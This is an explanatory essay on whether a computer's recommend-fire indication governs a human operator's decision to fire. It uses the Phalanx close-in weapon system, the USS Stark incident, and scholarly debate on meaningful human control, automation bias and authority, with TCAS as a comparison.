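# Human-in-the-loop firing decisions: can a computer be said to govern a human's decision to fire?

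## How a weapon and its operator share the work of firing

The Phalanx Close-In Weapon System is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that warships carry as a last defence against anti-ship missiles and aircraft. A computer searches for targets, tracks them and evaluates the threat. In one mode the computer also fires the gun, while in another it gives the operator a "recommend fire" indication and the operator fires. A weapon that works in the second way has a human in the loop, which means that it does not fire at a target until a person approves or releases the shot. Many people regard that human act as the line between an ordinary weapon and an autonomous one. Others doubt that the act matters much when a machine has already found the target, classed it as a threat and advised the shot. The disagreement over whether a computer can govern a human's decision to fire starts from how the machine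 and the person divide the work.

Phalanx dates from the late 1970s and is still in use. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a US Navy article, Kunstmann (2025) calls it the most widely deployed weapon of its kind and writes that such weapons are meant to respond faster than people can.

### Two modes of one gun

*Close-In Weapon System Radar*, part of the US Navy's training manual for fire controlmen (the sailors who run and repair weapon-control equipment), describes an automatic and a manual mode. In automatic mode, the computer program carries out the whole sequence from search to kill assessment (the check on whether the shots destroyed the target), including determining which target is a threat and engaging it. The operator can still disengage a target with a manual override. In manual mode, the operator fires after the system has identified the target as a threat and given the recommend-fire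 indication.

The argument for automatic mode is that it saves time. According to the same manual, less than a minute passes between the first detection of an anti-ship cruise missile and its engagement. Some of these missiles fly at about Mach 0.9 and others at more than Mach 2, or roughly 18 and 40 kilometres a minute near sea level. In manual mode, the operator has only the part of that minute that remains after the program has done its work.

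Manual mode is meant to reduce the risk of hitting the wrong thing. Captain Glenn Brindel commanded the frigate USS Stark when an Iraqi aircraft struck it with two missiles in May 1987. He told reporters that his crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at non-hostile, low-flying aircraft, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. His reason is plausible, but his account of that night is unreliable. He said that the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile hit. The Navy's 1987 investigation, since released in redacted form (U.S. Navy, 2018), found that the crew never put the gun in manual mode and that it stayed in "stand-by" throughout the attack. A gun may therefore be in neither of its two firing modes even when a person is nominally in charge of it.

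### The steps of an engagement

The training manual runs together several operations that are clearer as seven separate steps. The system detects an object, tracks its path, identifies it as a threat or as harmless, and selects it as the target. It may then recommend a shot. A person or a machine authorises the shot, which settles that this target may be fired on, and a person or a machine releases it by closing the firing circuit.

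| Step | Automatic mode | Manual mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Program | Program |
| Track | Program | Program |
| Identify as a threat | Program | Program |
| Select | Program | Program |
| Recommend | No separate step | Program, through the recommend-fire indication |
| Authorise | No one for the single target; the crew chose the mode beforehand | Operator |
| Release | Program | Operator |

The two modes differ only in whether the program or the operator carries out the last steps. The manual does not list selection separately, but the program does it in both modes, because the indication concerns a target that the program has already identified as a threat. By the time the operator has anything to do, the system has classified a radar echo as a threat and made a recommendation, so an operator who disagrees has to reject a conclusion the system has already reached.

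The operator's part still matters, however much work the machine has done, because the operator can prevent a mistaken shot by refusing to authorise or release it. A hospital consultant who signs off a treatment plan drawn up by others is in a similar position, and whether the signature is a decision depends on what the consultant does before signing.

The table also simplifies the human side, because "the operator" is often the last person in a chain. On Stark, a fire-control technician was responsible for Phalanx, and the watch also included a weapons control officer and a tactical action officer. U.S. Navy investigators recorded that neither of these officers nor the ship's executive officer ordered anyone to engage the Iraqi aircraft. On a ship organised this way, one person may authorise a shot by voice while another presses the button, so the recommendation could sway the officer, the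 technician or both, possibly to different degrees.

### What the operator sees and can press

Operators work the gun from a distance, either at a local control panel or at a remote one in the combat information centre, the compartment from which a warship's crew follows and fights a battle. A second Navy text, *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, designates the local panel Mk 339 and the remote panel Mk 340, and gives the two modes' fuller names as antiair warfare automatic and antiair warfare manual. The fire controlmen's manual names the panels but does not list their buttons or lamps, or specify whether the recommend-fire indication is a light, a line of text or a tone.

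After the attack on Stark, an unnamed official told the Los Angeles Times that in manual mode the gun would not have fired but should have given alarms (*Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*). So the system may alert the operator as well as display a judgement, although one anonymous remark is weak evidence. RGB Spectrum, which supplies a video processor for the system, describes a console display that overlays thermal camera video with a range table and data on tracking, weapons control and ammunition.

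The camera matters because it gives the operator a different kind of evidence from the radar's. Early upgrades to Phalanx mostly improved the machine's share of the work. According to the training manual, Block 1 (the Navy calls each major version a block) brought a better search antenna, and Block 1A added computing power so that the gun could track manoeuvring targets. Block 1B extended the gun's use to small boats and to slow or hovering aircraft. The manufacturer, RTX, says in *Last line of defense* that this version also added control stations where operators can visually track and identify targets before engagement. The operator therefore shares the work in the table's "identify" row with the program. An operator watching a helicopter hover can compare the picture with the machine's classification, but the camera helps much less against a missile at twice the speed of sound, because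 there is hardly time to look.

Whether the operator can fire in manual mode without a recommendation from the system bears heavily on the dispute. According to the training manual, the operator fires "after" the indication. This could describe an interlock, a device that keeps the firing circuit dead until the program has found a threat. It could also describe only the procedure a trained crew follows, with nothing to stop an operator who fires early. The visual identification that Block 1B allows does not resolve this ambiguity, because an operator might identify a boat by eye and still have to wait for the program.

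Such gating exists on naval guns. *Gunnery Officer*, a description of duties and consoles on the Federation of American Scientists website, covers the equipment that controls a ship's five-inch guns. The functions it lists include enabling and disabling the firing circuits of the weapons control console, so an operator's attempt to fire can depend on whether someone has enabled a circuit. The wiring diagram would show whether the Phalanx program controls a similar circuit in manual mode.

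The difference between the two designs is easy to state. Let R stand for the recommendation and H for the operator's act of firing.

- In manual mode with an interlock, the gun fires only if both R and H occur.
- In manual mode without an interlock, H alone is enough.
- In automatic mode there is no H. The gun fires once the program has made the judgement that would otherwise produce R, unless the operator overrides it.

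With an interlock, the computer and the operator can each veto any shot, and neither can fire alone. Without an interlock, the operator could fire at something the computer had missed or rated harmless, and the computer's recommendation would be advice in the ordinary sense. A veto gives the computer real power over the operator, but the power to prevent shots does not imply the power to cause them.

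### From one gun to a whole ship

The Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) uses the same arrangement on a larger scale. It consists of software and commercial hardware that link the sensors and weapons, including Phalanx, on US Navy ships without the Aegis combat system. It combines detections from separate radars with data from receivers that pick up an enemy's electronic emissions and from the identification-friend-or-foe system, which queries aircraft by radio. It then builds a single track for each target and ranks the threats.

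According to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, crews can use SSDS as anything from a decision aid to an automatic weapon. As an aid, it only recommends when to engage and with which system, showing operators a "recommend engage" display. In automatic mode, it fires the weapons itself, jams the enemy's electronics, launches chaff or a decoy, or does several of these at once.

Advice from SSDS covers the choice of weapon as well as when to fire, and it is also harder to check. An operator who doubted a combined track would have to compare the separate sensors within a minute, the same time limit that made automation attractive. But a track that several independent sensors support should be right more often than one from a single radar. An operator may therefore have good reason to rely on it, and heavy reliance alone is not evidence that the operator has stopped thinking.

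### Loops, levels and decision support

People usually describe these arrangements in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop when the weapon waits for a person to approve or release the shot, as Phalanx does in manual mode. A human is on the loop when the weapon fires by itself unless a supervising person stops it, as Phalanx does in automatic mode with someone at the override. A human is out of the loop when the weapon selects and fires with nobody in a position to approve or stop the shot. Automatic mode comes close to this if the panel is unattended or the engagement is over before anyone can react. The terms describe the person's place in the sequence but not how much the person knows or how much time they have.

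Machines can also be classified by their output. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Legal definitions vary. A person may supervise the weapon and keep an override, but it can work without that person, and it does not have to use artificial intelligence. A decision-support system gives information to people who decide, such as relevant facts, forecasts or recommended actions.

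In automatic mode, Phalanx meets the description of an autonomous weapon. When a sailor switches it to manual, the same program, using the same radar, does what a decision-support system does, except that the operator's button fires the gun. Blanchard and Bruun note that the distinction between the two categories can blur in practice, but they say it still matters because an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can use force at once, while a decision-support system's error does harm only if a person acts on it. Brindel's argument for manual mode applies the same reasoning to Phalanx. Its strength depends on how likely the person is to catch the error.

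Decision-support systems can also be used earlier in the targeting process than a naval gun. Blanchard and Bruun divide military targeting into setting objectives, developing target lists and choosing means, executing the mission, and assessing the result. All seven steps of a Phalanx engagement fall within the execution phase. Software that helps draw up a target list may shape a decision to use force days before anyone sits at a firing panel.

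Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* sets out five levels of human control, a finer scale than the loop terms provide. Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns on autonomous weapons, adapted the levels from research on how people supervise machines.

| Level | Arrangement | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about the target before starting any attack | The ideal |
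| 2 | The program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a human must approve | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a human has a short time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects and attacks with no human involved | Unacceptable |

Phalanx in manual mode fits level 3, and in automatic mode with a watchful operator it fits level 4. Sharkey thus rejects both, even though manual mode has a human in the loop. He argues from psychology that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one, and that stress or hurry disrupts the slow one. When people think fast, they tend to accept what they are offered, suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. On this view, a person who only has to approve a target that a program has selected will often approve it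 without looking for reasons to refuse. Sharkey's conditions for adequate control include full awareness of the target area, active mental participation in the attack and enough time to deliberate, which a Phalanx operator with a few seconds left does not have.

Somebody has to establish that an apparent inbound missile is a missile, which was the point of Brindel's worry about low-flying aircraft. Beyond that, an inbound missile leaves little to weigh under Sharkey's conditions, which concern the nature of a target, the necessity of striking it and the incidental harm that might follow. He may have had a different kind of attack in mind. Another limit of the levels is that they rate arrangements, and two operators at level 3 may behave quite differently. One might compare the indication with the thermal picture and the ship's other reports, and hold fire when they conflict, while the other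 fires whenever the indication appears. The second operator's shots follow the program's judgements as closely as they would in automatic mode, yet the log of either engagement could show only that the system was in manual mode, that it recommended firing and that the operator fired.

In manual mode, the operator closes the firing circuit. This is undisputed, but it doesn't establish whether the computer governs the shot, which depends on what determines whether the operator closes the circuit. The dispute is about whether, when an operator fires on a recommendation, the recommendation settles that the operator will fire or informs a choice that the operator still makes.

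## Three answers to who decides

People who write about weapons like Phalanx disagree about whether the operator decides to fire. Some hold that whoever fires has decided to fire, and that the computer's recommendation was only evidence. Others hold that the computer effectively decides once the operator has neither the time nor the means to disagree. Still others think the answer varies from shot to shot, depending on what the operator could know and do. Most of these writers discuss autonomous weapons in general and few mention a recommend-fire indication, so applying their arguments to a shot the computer recommended takes some care.

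### The operator decides

Officers have long ordered fire based on other people's reports. A lookout reports a periscope that the officer of the watch cannot see from the bridge, and the officer orders the guns to fire. We would not say that the lookout decided to fire. The report gave the officer a reason, and the officer judged it good enough. On this view, a computer's recommend-fire indication is the same kind of report, based on radar instead of sight.

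In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger officer, describes a case of this kind among soldiers. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan. About twenty hours into a firefight, his snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

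All of Ramos's reports pointed the same way, so he had about as little reason to refuse as an operator who sees the recommend-fire indication. Yet it would be odd to say that the snipers governed his decision. If an officer who relies heavily on mistaken human reports still makes the decision, then it seems that an operator who relies just as heavily on a machine's reports does too. Ramos thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day, but he opposes letting the machine "make the call, not just inform it", because in his view AI computes but does not judge. He is writing about ground combat, and he allows that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean, where Phalanx is used. His case for keeping a person in charge is therefore weaker for a naval gun, but his distinction between making a call and informing it applies anywhere.

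Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomy in weapons in 2023, starts from responsibility in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He would drop talk of humans in or on the loop, because it implies a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. He cares that a person makes an informed decision before anyone uses force. In his first example, Phalanx, he finds human judgment at two points even in automatic mode, which he says is for when more threats arrive than a person can track. A commander authorised the use of the system to protect the ship, and an operator chose the mode. He reasons the same way about a future missile that would look for its own target after launch. Nobody could overrule it in flight, but a commander would have authorised the force and an operator would have launched the missile, as happens with radar-guided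 missiles today.

Horowitz does not discuss recommend-fire indications, but his argument extends to them easily. If switching to automatic mode supplies the human judgment for every shot that follows, pressing the button for a single shot must supply at least as much.

Responsibility is another reason not to call the shot the computer's. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, recall the Nuremberg tribunal's remark that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". They fear that when a weapon makes its own targeting decisions, everyone involved will have an excuse. The commander can say that nobody could have foreseen the error, and the programmers and manufacturers can say that their part was small. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not hold that whoever fires has decided, but those who do can argue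 that calling an advised shot the computer's decision gives the same excuse to an operator who could have held fire.

Treating advised shots as machine decisions would also blur a distinction that governments rely on. In November 2014, Lord Astor of Hever wrote in a parliamentary answer for the UK Ministry of Defence that a human authorises every release of weapons in British operations. He named Phalanx as one of the few systems that acquire targets themselves, and added that a human must still authorise release. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes this answer as a sign of how little scrutiny such systems receive. But if advised shots were machine decisions, it would be hard to describe what a crew changes when it switches the gun from manual to automatic.

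The lookout comparison has weaknesses. An officer knows what sort of mistake a tired lookout makes and can ask whether he is sure. Machines make mistakes that no lookout would. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite image-recognition systems that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles under adversarial testing. Phalanx evaluates radar tracks rather than photographs, so these examples do not apply to it directly, but an operator who does not know how the program goes wrong still cannot discount its advice the way an officer discounts a nervous sailor's. The indication also goes further than a lookout's report, because it recommends what to do about what is there.

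Horowitz's argument has a different limitation, because it implies that the automatic shot is a human decision too. It can establish that somebody is responsible for the shot, but not that the operator made a decision about this particular target. Accepting responsibility doesn't establish that either, since a captain is responsible for a grounding that happened while he was asleep. The order in Afghanistan was Ramos's own because he could have withheld it and had some basis for doing so. The critics start by asking whether a Phalanx operator has any such basis.

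### The computer decides in effect

If an operator has a few seconds, sees only what the system displays, and has learned in training to trust it, pressing the button adds nothing to the system's recommendation. The navy could replace the operator with a relay that closes whenever the recommendation appears, and the ship would fire the same shots. Sharkey rejects mere human approval for this reason. If he is right about how people think in a hurry, the system's designers can predict what the operator will do.

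Heather Roff and Richard Moyes came close to describing the Phalanx case in a 2016 paper for Article 36, the British organisation that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". In a passage that Bode and Watts quote, they deny that a person has any real control over a weapon if he only fires when a computer prompts him and has no clear grasp of the situation. This leaves open the possibility that an operator who understands what is happening and presses the same button does exercise such control.

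Bode and Watts, two scholars of international relations who support a treaty on autonomous weapons, use history to argue that computers have eroded human control over weapons. During the Second World War, the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight calculated how far ahead of an aircraft to aim, but the gunner still followed the aircraft by eye. As aircraft and missiles became faster, designers gave more of the work to computers, and the operator's job changed from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Bode and Watts call the remaining control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate at the speed and complexity at which the systems work, and each small transfer of tasks to the machine has made human control less meaningful.

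Bode and Watts add that hardly anyone debated these changes in public, so practice set the standard for an acceptable human role. States kept calling the arrangement human control. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. It reasoned that they work within tight limits, fire at munitions rather than people and allow a human to override them. Bode and Watts think this view is too lenient towards existing weapons.

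Their evidence comes partly from a catalogue of 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated. It covers eleven close-in weapons such as Phalanx, eleven systems that defend a wider area and six that intercept ballistic missiles. The entries describe how upgrades changed each system and which functions it automates. Where data were available, Bode and Watts also recorded the time from detecting a target to engaging it and the number of targets the system can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much room a person has to decide. For five of the close-in weapons (Crotale, Goalkeeper, Kashtan-M, Pantsir-S1 and Rapier), the reported time is around six seconds. The Russian S-400 reportedly needs nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts ask how a person could deliberate and, if necessary, abort an attack in that time.

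The six-second figure is weaker evidence against human control of an advised shot than it looks. It describes how fast the machines can act in automatic mode, and Phalanx is not among the five. In manual mode the gun fires only when the operator acts, though the incoming missile still limits the time available. The indicators also don't measure what operators did. The authors compiled the catalogue from manufacturers' publicity, government releases, research reports and the press. They ask readers to treat the entries as indicative, because much about these systems is secret, sources mean different things by "autonomous" and the rules under which crews operate are largely unknown. They also chose the systems deliberately, partly to include some that had shot down airliners. The catalogue is decent evidence that machines have taken over more of the work. The further claim, that the remaining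 human choice is empty, rests on the authors' studies of five shootdowns and on research into how people supervise machines.

Some upgrades have also given the operator more information, so a more automated weapon does not always leave the operator with fewer grounds to disagree with it. Thales, which makes Crotale, says the system's infrared camera lets a person tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, while radar shows only that something is flying. This is a manufacturer's claim, but the camera on Phalanx Block 1B has the same purpose.

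Bode and Watts are not consistent about where an advised shot belongs. When they adapt Sharkey's levels, they class human approval of a target selected by a program as "on the loop". They argue that at machine speed this approval turns into a veto with a time limit, which would make the two modes of Phalanx much the same. Elsewhere in the same report, they class the manual mode of air defence systems as "in the loop", because operators deliberate about specific targets or choose from a list. A Phalanx operator who waits for the indication may do neither. The claim that approval turns into a veto is also too strong, because if the operator freezes, the gun fires in automatic mode but not in manual mode.

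Their better argument is that the operator's role is both minimal and impossibly complex. The operator has little to do until the program makes a mistake, but recognising the mistake takes knowledge of how the program classifies targets and where it fails. People used to gain that kind of knowledge by doing the work that the program now does. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked for many years on the US Army's Patriot missile system, has warned about the operator who becomes a "warm body" at a console. British investigators of a 2003 incident, in which a Patriot crew with about a minute to decide shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, reported that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. An operator who has learned to accept recommendations and cannot tell a bad one from a good one hardly makes a choice by accepting, however long he has.

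Those who credit the operator with the decision have a good reply to the argument from speed. A driver who brakes for a child takes less than a second, and nobody doubts that the driver did it. But the driver can see the child, so the comparison helps only an operator with some view of the target. A more promising reply is that the operator decided earlier. Suppose a sailor decides at the start of a watch to fire at anything that approaches at twice the speed of sound, unless friendly aircraft are in the area. When the indication appears and the sailor fires, he is carrying out his own policy, which a relay does not have, and the computer has only signalled that the moment has come. This reply moves the decision back to a time when the operator could think, much as Horowitz does with the commander. But it works only if operators really have such policies and would hold fire when the exception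 applied, and that is a question about how operators behave.

### It depends on the conditions

Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher of science, think that any single rule for all weapons will go wrong. They criticise a Dutch government proposal that treats commanders' control as sufficient if they exercise it when planning an attack. Circumstances can change after a weapon has started searching for targets, and civilians may come into view. They also reject a ban on all autonomy, because it would rule out using Phalanx even to defend against incoming missiles and shells, which hardly anyone has objected to.

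They start instead from the human's role, which they divide into three jobs. As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or doing excessive harm. As an "accountability attractor", the person's involvement is enough for a court to hold someone criminally responsible if the attack breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, and not an artefact, takes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. Human control is meaningful only if the person does all three jobs. An operator who approves every recommendation does the first job badly, even if he is easy to blame afterwards. Bode and Watts make a related complaint that, after shootdowns, investigators and the public find it easier to fault the operator than to question the automation.

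The amount of control the three jobs require depends on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how predictably it behaves. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's levels. By default, a human should choose the target, either unaided (level 1) or from options a program suggests (level 2). States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Human approval of a program's target (level 3) might be enough against crewed targets in places without civilians, such as the high seas. The power to override (level 4) might be enough for a purely defensive weapon that fires only at objects. If states agreed on these exceptions, Phalanx would need different levels of control for different targets, since the gun can fire at missiles, aircraft and boats.

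| Target | Least human control required | Manual mode (level 3) | Automatic mode with an override (level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Level 4 | Enough | Enough |
| Crewed aircraft or boat, no civilians in the area | Level 3 | Enough | Not enough |
| Crewed aircraft or boat among civilian traffic | Level 2 | Not enough | Not enough |

This scheme sets how much control to demand, and a shot could fall short of it and still be the operator's decision. But Amoroso and Tamburrini also discuss whose decision a shot is, using guided missiles as examples. Suppose an operator fires a salvo at a particular line of enemy tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Nobody would doubt that the operator chose the targets. Britain's Brimstone missile, however, has a mode in which it searches a designated area and hits what it finds there. The operator has reason to believe that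 the area contains valid targets but has not picked any out, so Amoroso and Tamburrini cautiously conclude that the weapon appears to take the targeting decision. This mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would let a person select the target by laser.

The test in these examples is whether a person used their own judgment about the thing the weapon hit. An operator who watches a boat turn towards the ship on the thermal camera and then fires on the recommendation seems to pass, but one who only approves a symbol on a screen may not. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept bare approval for attacks planned in advance, because people have already chosen the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. With Phalanx, nobody has chosen the target beforehand, so more depends on the operator's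 approval.

Other writers have tried to list what an operator needs. Bode and Watts, who think that control has often become meaningless, do not think that it has to be. They set three conditions:

- The operator understands how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses.
- The operator understands the situation around the target well enough.
- The operator is able to scrutinise the system's targeting decisions and does not simply trust them.

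They also expect the operator to be able to abort the attack, and they caution that training is necessary but will not ensure all this by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini give some of the responsibility to designers, whose systems should present information that a person can understand and give reasons for suggesting a target. A 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which Bode and Watts discuss, adds limits on the weapon and its surroundings, such as the types of target it may attack, how long it may operate and zones from which people are excluded. Such limits leave the operator fewer mistakes to catch, for example when a gun can fire only at fast, low objects in an empty sea.

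For an advised shot, these lists come down to time, information from a source other than the advising program, and real freedom to refuse. Each is of little use without the others. For example, a minute to think does not help an operator who can consult only the display that produced the recommendation. Freedom to refuse is the easiest to overlook, because in manual mode the operator can always physically decline to fire. But refusing a sound recommendation may lead to the loss of the ship, while an operator who follows a bad one has at least done what the system advised. After the attack on USS Stark, the US Navy loosened its rules of engagement in the Gulf, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress that a commander's first responsibility was to the safety of his ship and crew. An operator in that climate had good reason to expect more trouble for holding fire than for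 firing.

Blanchard and Bruun also give a conditional answer, for decision-support systems in general. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, can turn the person who receives a recommendation into a "passive approver". They present this as a risk that depends on how people use the system. If so, designers may be able to reduce it. One way to try is Ramos's suggestion of software that flags contradictions between sensors, which would give an operator a specific reason to hold fire. He suggests it as something that might have helped his platoon and reports no test of it.

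Horowitz objects to all such conditions. He writes that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a degree of supervision that many precision-guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates does not see the target. If deciding requires independent information, then artillery crews have never decided to fire. The usual response is that several people can share control. The crew relies on an observer who saw the target and an officer who approved it, and together they meet the conditions. That response works for artillery but is harder to apply to Phalanx, where a program did the observing.

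Critics object that the conditions never hold when it matters. Bode and Watts write that, in situations like the shootdowns they studied, the requirements for meaningful control are typically lacking, if not impossible to meet. They may well be right about a missile at Mach 2, in which case the conditional answer gives the same result as Sharkey's. The two answers differ for a helicopter that hovers within camera range for several minutes. On the conditional view, pressing the same button can be a decision in the helicopter case and a formality in the missile case. This seems a point in the view's favour, since the two operators are in different positions.

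Its weakness is vagueness, since nobody has established how many seconds are enough or how independent a second sensor has to be. Amoroso and Tamburrini see the "constructive ambiguity" of meaningful human control as an advantage because it lets states with different views negotiate. That ambiguity would be less useful to an investigator who has to determine whether a particular sailor decided to fire.

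### Where the answers part

Some of the disagreement is about what "govern" means. People who say the operator decides point to the operator's power to refuse, which exists even if it is never used. Their critics ask what would have happened if the computer had made a different recommendation. Both can be right about the same shot, because an operator who is free to refuse every recommendation may still fire exactly when the computer advises it.

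The lookout comparison fits a status display such as "unknown aircraft, descending" quite well but a command display such as "engage" badly, because a lookout who said that would be giving an order. The arrangement of the controls matters because whether the operator is approving or vetoing depends on what the weapon does when the operator does nothing. It also matters whether the operator could have fired without the recommendation.

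Evidence about how operators behave could refute the claim that a relay could replace them. The button press adds something if operators reject a good share of wrong recommendations, but the power to refuse does little to protect anyone if they reject almost none. The law could still treat the shot as the operator's whatever the evidence shows, because the law can hold a person responsible for an act without first establishing how freely that person chose it.

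## What it would take for a computer to govern a decision

The claim that a computer's recommendation settles whether the operator fires can mean several things. An investigator could check who closed the firing circuit, try to work out what the operator would have done if the recommendation had been wrong, look for a rule that obliged the operator to obey, or look for a person whose reasons the shot reflected. These four tests can give different results for the same shot.

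### Who closes the circuit

The physical test is the easiest to apply. Under this test, the decision belongs to whoever closes the firing circuit, which in manual mode is the operator. An investigator can usually determine who closed it from the wiring and the log.

The physical test gives odd results even without a computer. If an officer orders a technician to fire and the technician presses the button, the test makes the shot the technician's decision and not the officer's, which hardly anyone would accept. An order can determine what another person does, and perhaps a recommendation can too. A relay wired to the recommend-fire indication would also pass the test, since it closes the circuit just as a sailor does.

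*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains why causing an outcome is not the same as controlling it. A person may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more, or may have too little information and too few options. Even a person who makes a large and deliberate contribution may lack control if the circumstances overwhelm them or they do not know what the system can do. The paper compares such cases to acting on a phobia or under a powerful drug, where the person's mind causes the behaviour, but not in a way that responds to reasons.

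The physical test still narrows the possibilities, because in manual mode the computer can govern a shot only through what the operator believes, has learned to do without thinking, or takes to be his duty.

### What the operator would have done otherwise

The counterfactual test compares what the operator did with what he would have done in a slightly different situation. There are two ways to vary the situation, and they measure different things.

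Suppose a sailor fires at an inbound missile on the gun's recommendation. The recommendation made a difference if he would have held fire without it, but so does all useful advice. A driver who turns back because the radio reports a closed bridge would have driven on without the report, and she still made the decision herself. We can also ask what the sailor would have done if the gun had made the same recommendation about an airliner. If he would still have fired, his shot depended on the recommendation and not on anything he knew about the target, whereas if he would have refused, he was using the recommendation as evidence.

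Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a similar idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. Nozick held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false, and would hold it if it were true. In their example, a viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. Rain stops the match, and the broadcaster switches to a recording of last year's final. The viewer comes back, sees Federer at match point and concludes that he has won. Federer does go on to win, so the belief is true, but the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost, and so did not know it. A sailor who fires at everything the gun recommends is in much the same position when the target really is a missile.

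A single shot rarely shows what an operator would have done otherwise, but a long series can. Suppose a system issues 1,000 prompts to fire, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Operator A approves all of them. Operator B approves 890 of the right prompts and 20 of the wrong ones. Operator C refuses one prompt in ten at random, and so on average approves 810 of the right prompts and 90 of the wrong ones.

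| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right prompts approved (of 900) | 900 | 890 | 810 |
| Wrong prompts approved (of 100) | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Approval rate | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| Wrong shots stopped | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| Share of shots fired that were wrong | 10% | 2.2% | 10% |

B stops eight times as many wrong shots as C, although their approval rates are almost the same and C looks slightly more sceptical by that measure. C's refusals don't reduce the share of wrong shots among those that remain, which is one in ten, just as with A. C also leaves 90 real threats unengaged, compared with B's 10.

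A better measure subtracts the rate at which an operator refuses right prompts from the rate at which the same operator refuses wrong ones:

*d* = P(refuse | prompt wrong) − P(refuse | prompt right)

- For A, *d* = 0/100 − 0/900 = 0.
- For B, *d* = 80/100 − 10/900 ≈ 0.79.
- For C, *d* = 10/100 − 90/900 = 0.

Medical statisticians call this quantity Youden's index and use it to judge how well a diagnostic test separates the sick from the healthy. Here it measures how well the operator separates bad recommendations from good ones. A study of how often people follow a machine's recommendations to shoot therefore has to include bad recommendations and count refusals of both good and bad ones.

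A score of zero does not prove that the computer governs. An operator who refused every prompt would also score zero, because both refusal rates would be 1, but the computer would not govern that operator. C scores zero too, but the recommendation and chance together determine whether C fires. Another sailor might approve every prompt because he watches the thermal camera and would have fired at the same targets with the recommend-fire indication switched off. If all the prompts he received were right, his record would look the same as A's. The case that the computer governs is strong only when an operator nearly always fires with a prompt, seldom fires at similar targets without one, and refuses wrong prompts no more often than right ones.

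### Whether a rule binds the operator

An operator might be able to tell good prompts from bad ones and still have orders to obey them all, so the rule test concerns the operator's duty.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of what it means to be under an authority, most fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). People weigh advice together with everything else they know, but Raz argued that an authority's directive replaces reasons they would otherwise have weighed. His model is an arbitrator who considers the merits on both sides of a dispute after the two parties have agreed to accept the ruling. Neither party can then treat the ruling as one consideration among others, because that would reopen the dispute it was supposed to end. Raz thought that an authority normally deserves obedience if people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, when they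 obey than when they judge for themselves.

Airliners carry a computer in nearly this position. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates when each will come closest. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident review by the US aviation regulator, describes two kinds of warning. Above 20,000 feet, a "traffic advisory" comes 48 seconds before the closest approach. The crew should look for the other aircraft and prepare, but not manoeuvre. A "resolution advisory", such as "climb, climb", comes at 35 seconds, and the crew should immediately climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute without asking air traffic control. The pilot still flies the manoeuvre by hand. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew is advised to climb and the other to descend.

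The same computer thus issues one output that pilots treat as information and another that they normally have to follow. Investigators of a 2002 collision, quoted in the regulator's review, gave the reason that an advisory appears only when other safeguards have failed, and a crew that stopped to consult the controller or check other instruments might use up the time left to avoid a crash. This fits Raz's account well, because crews that weighed each advisory against their own view of the traffic would lose the speed and coordination that make the system worth having.

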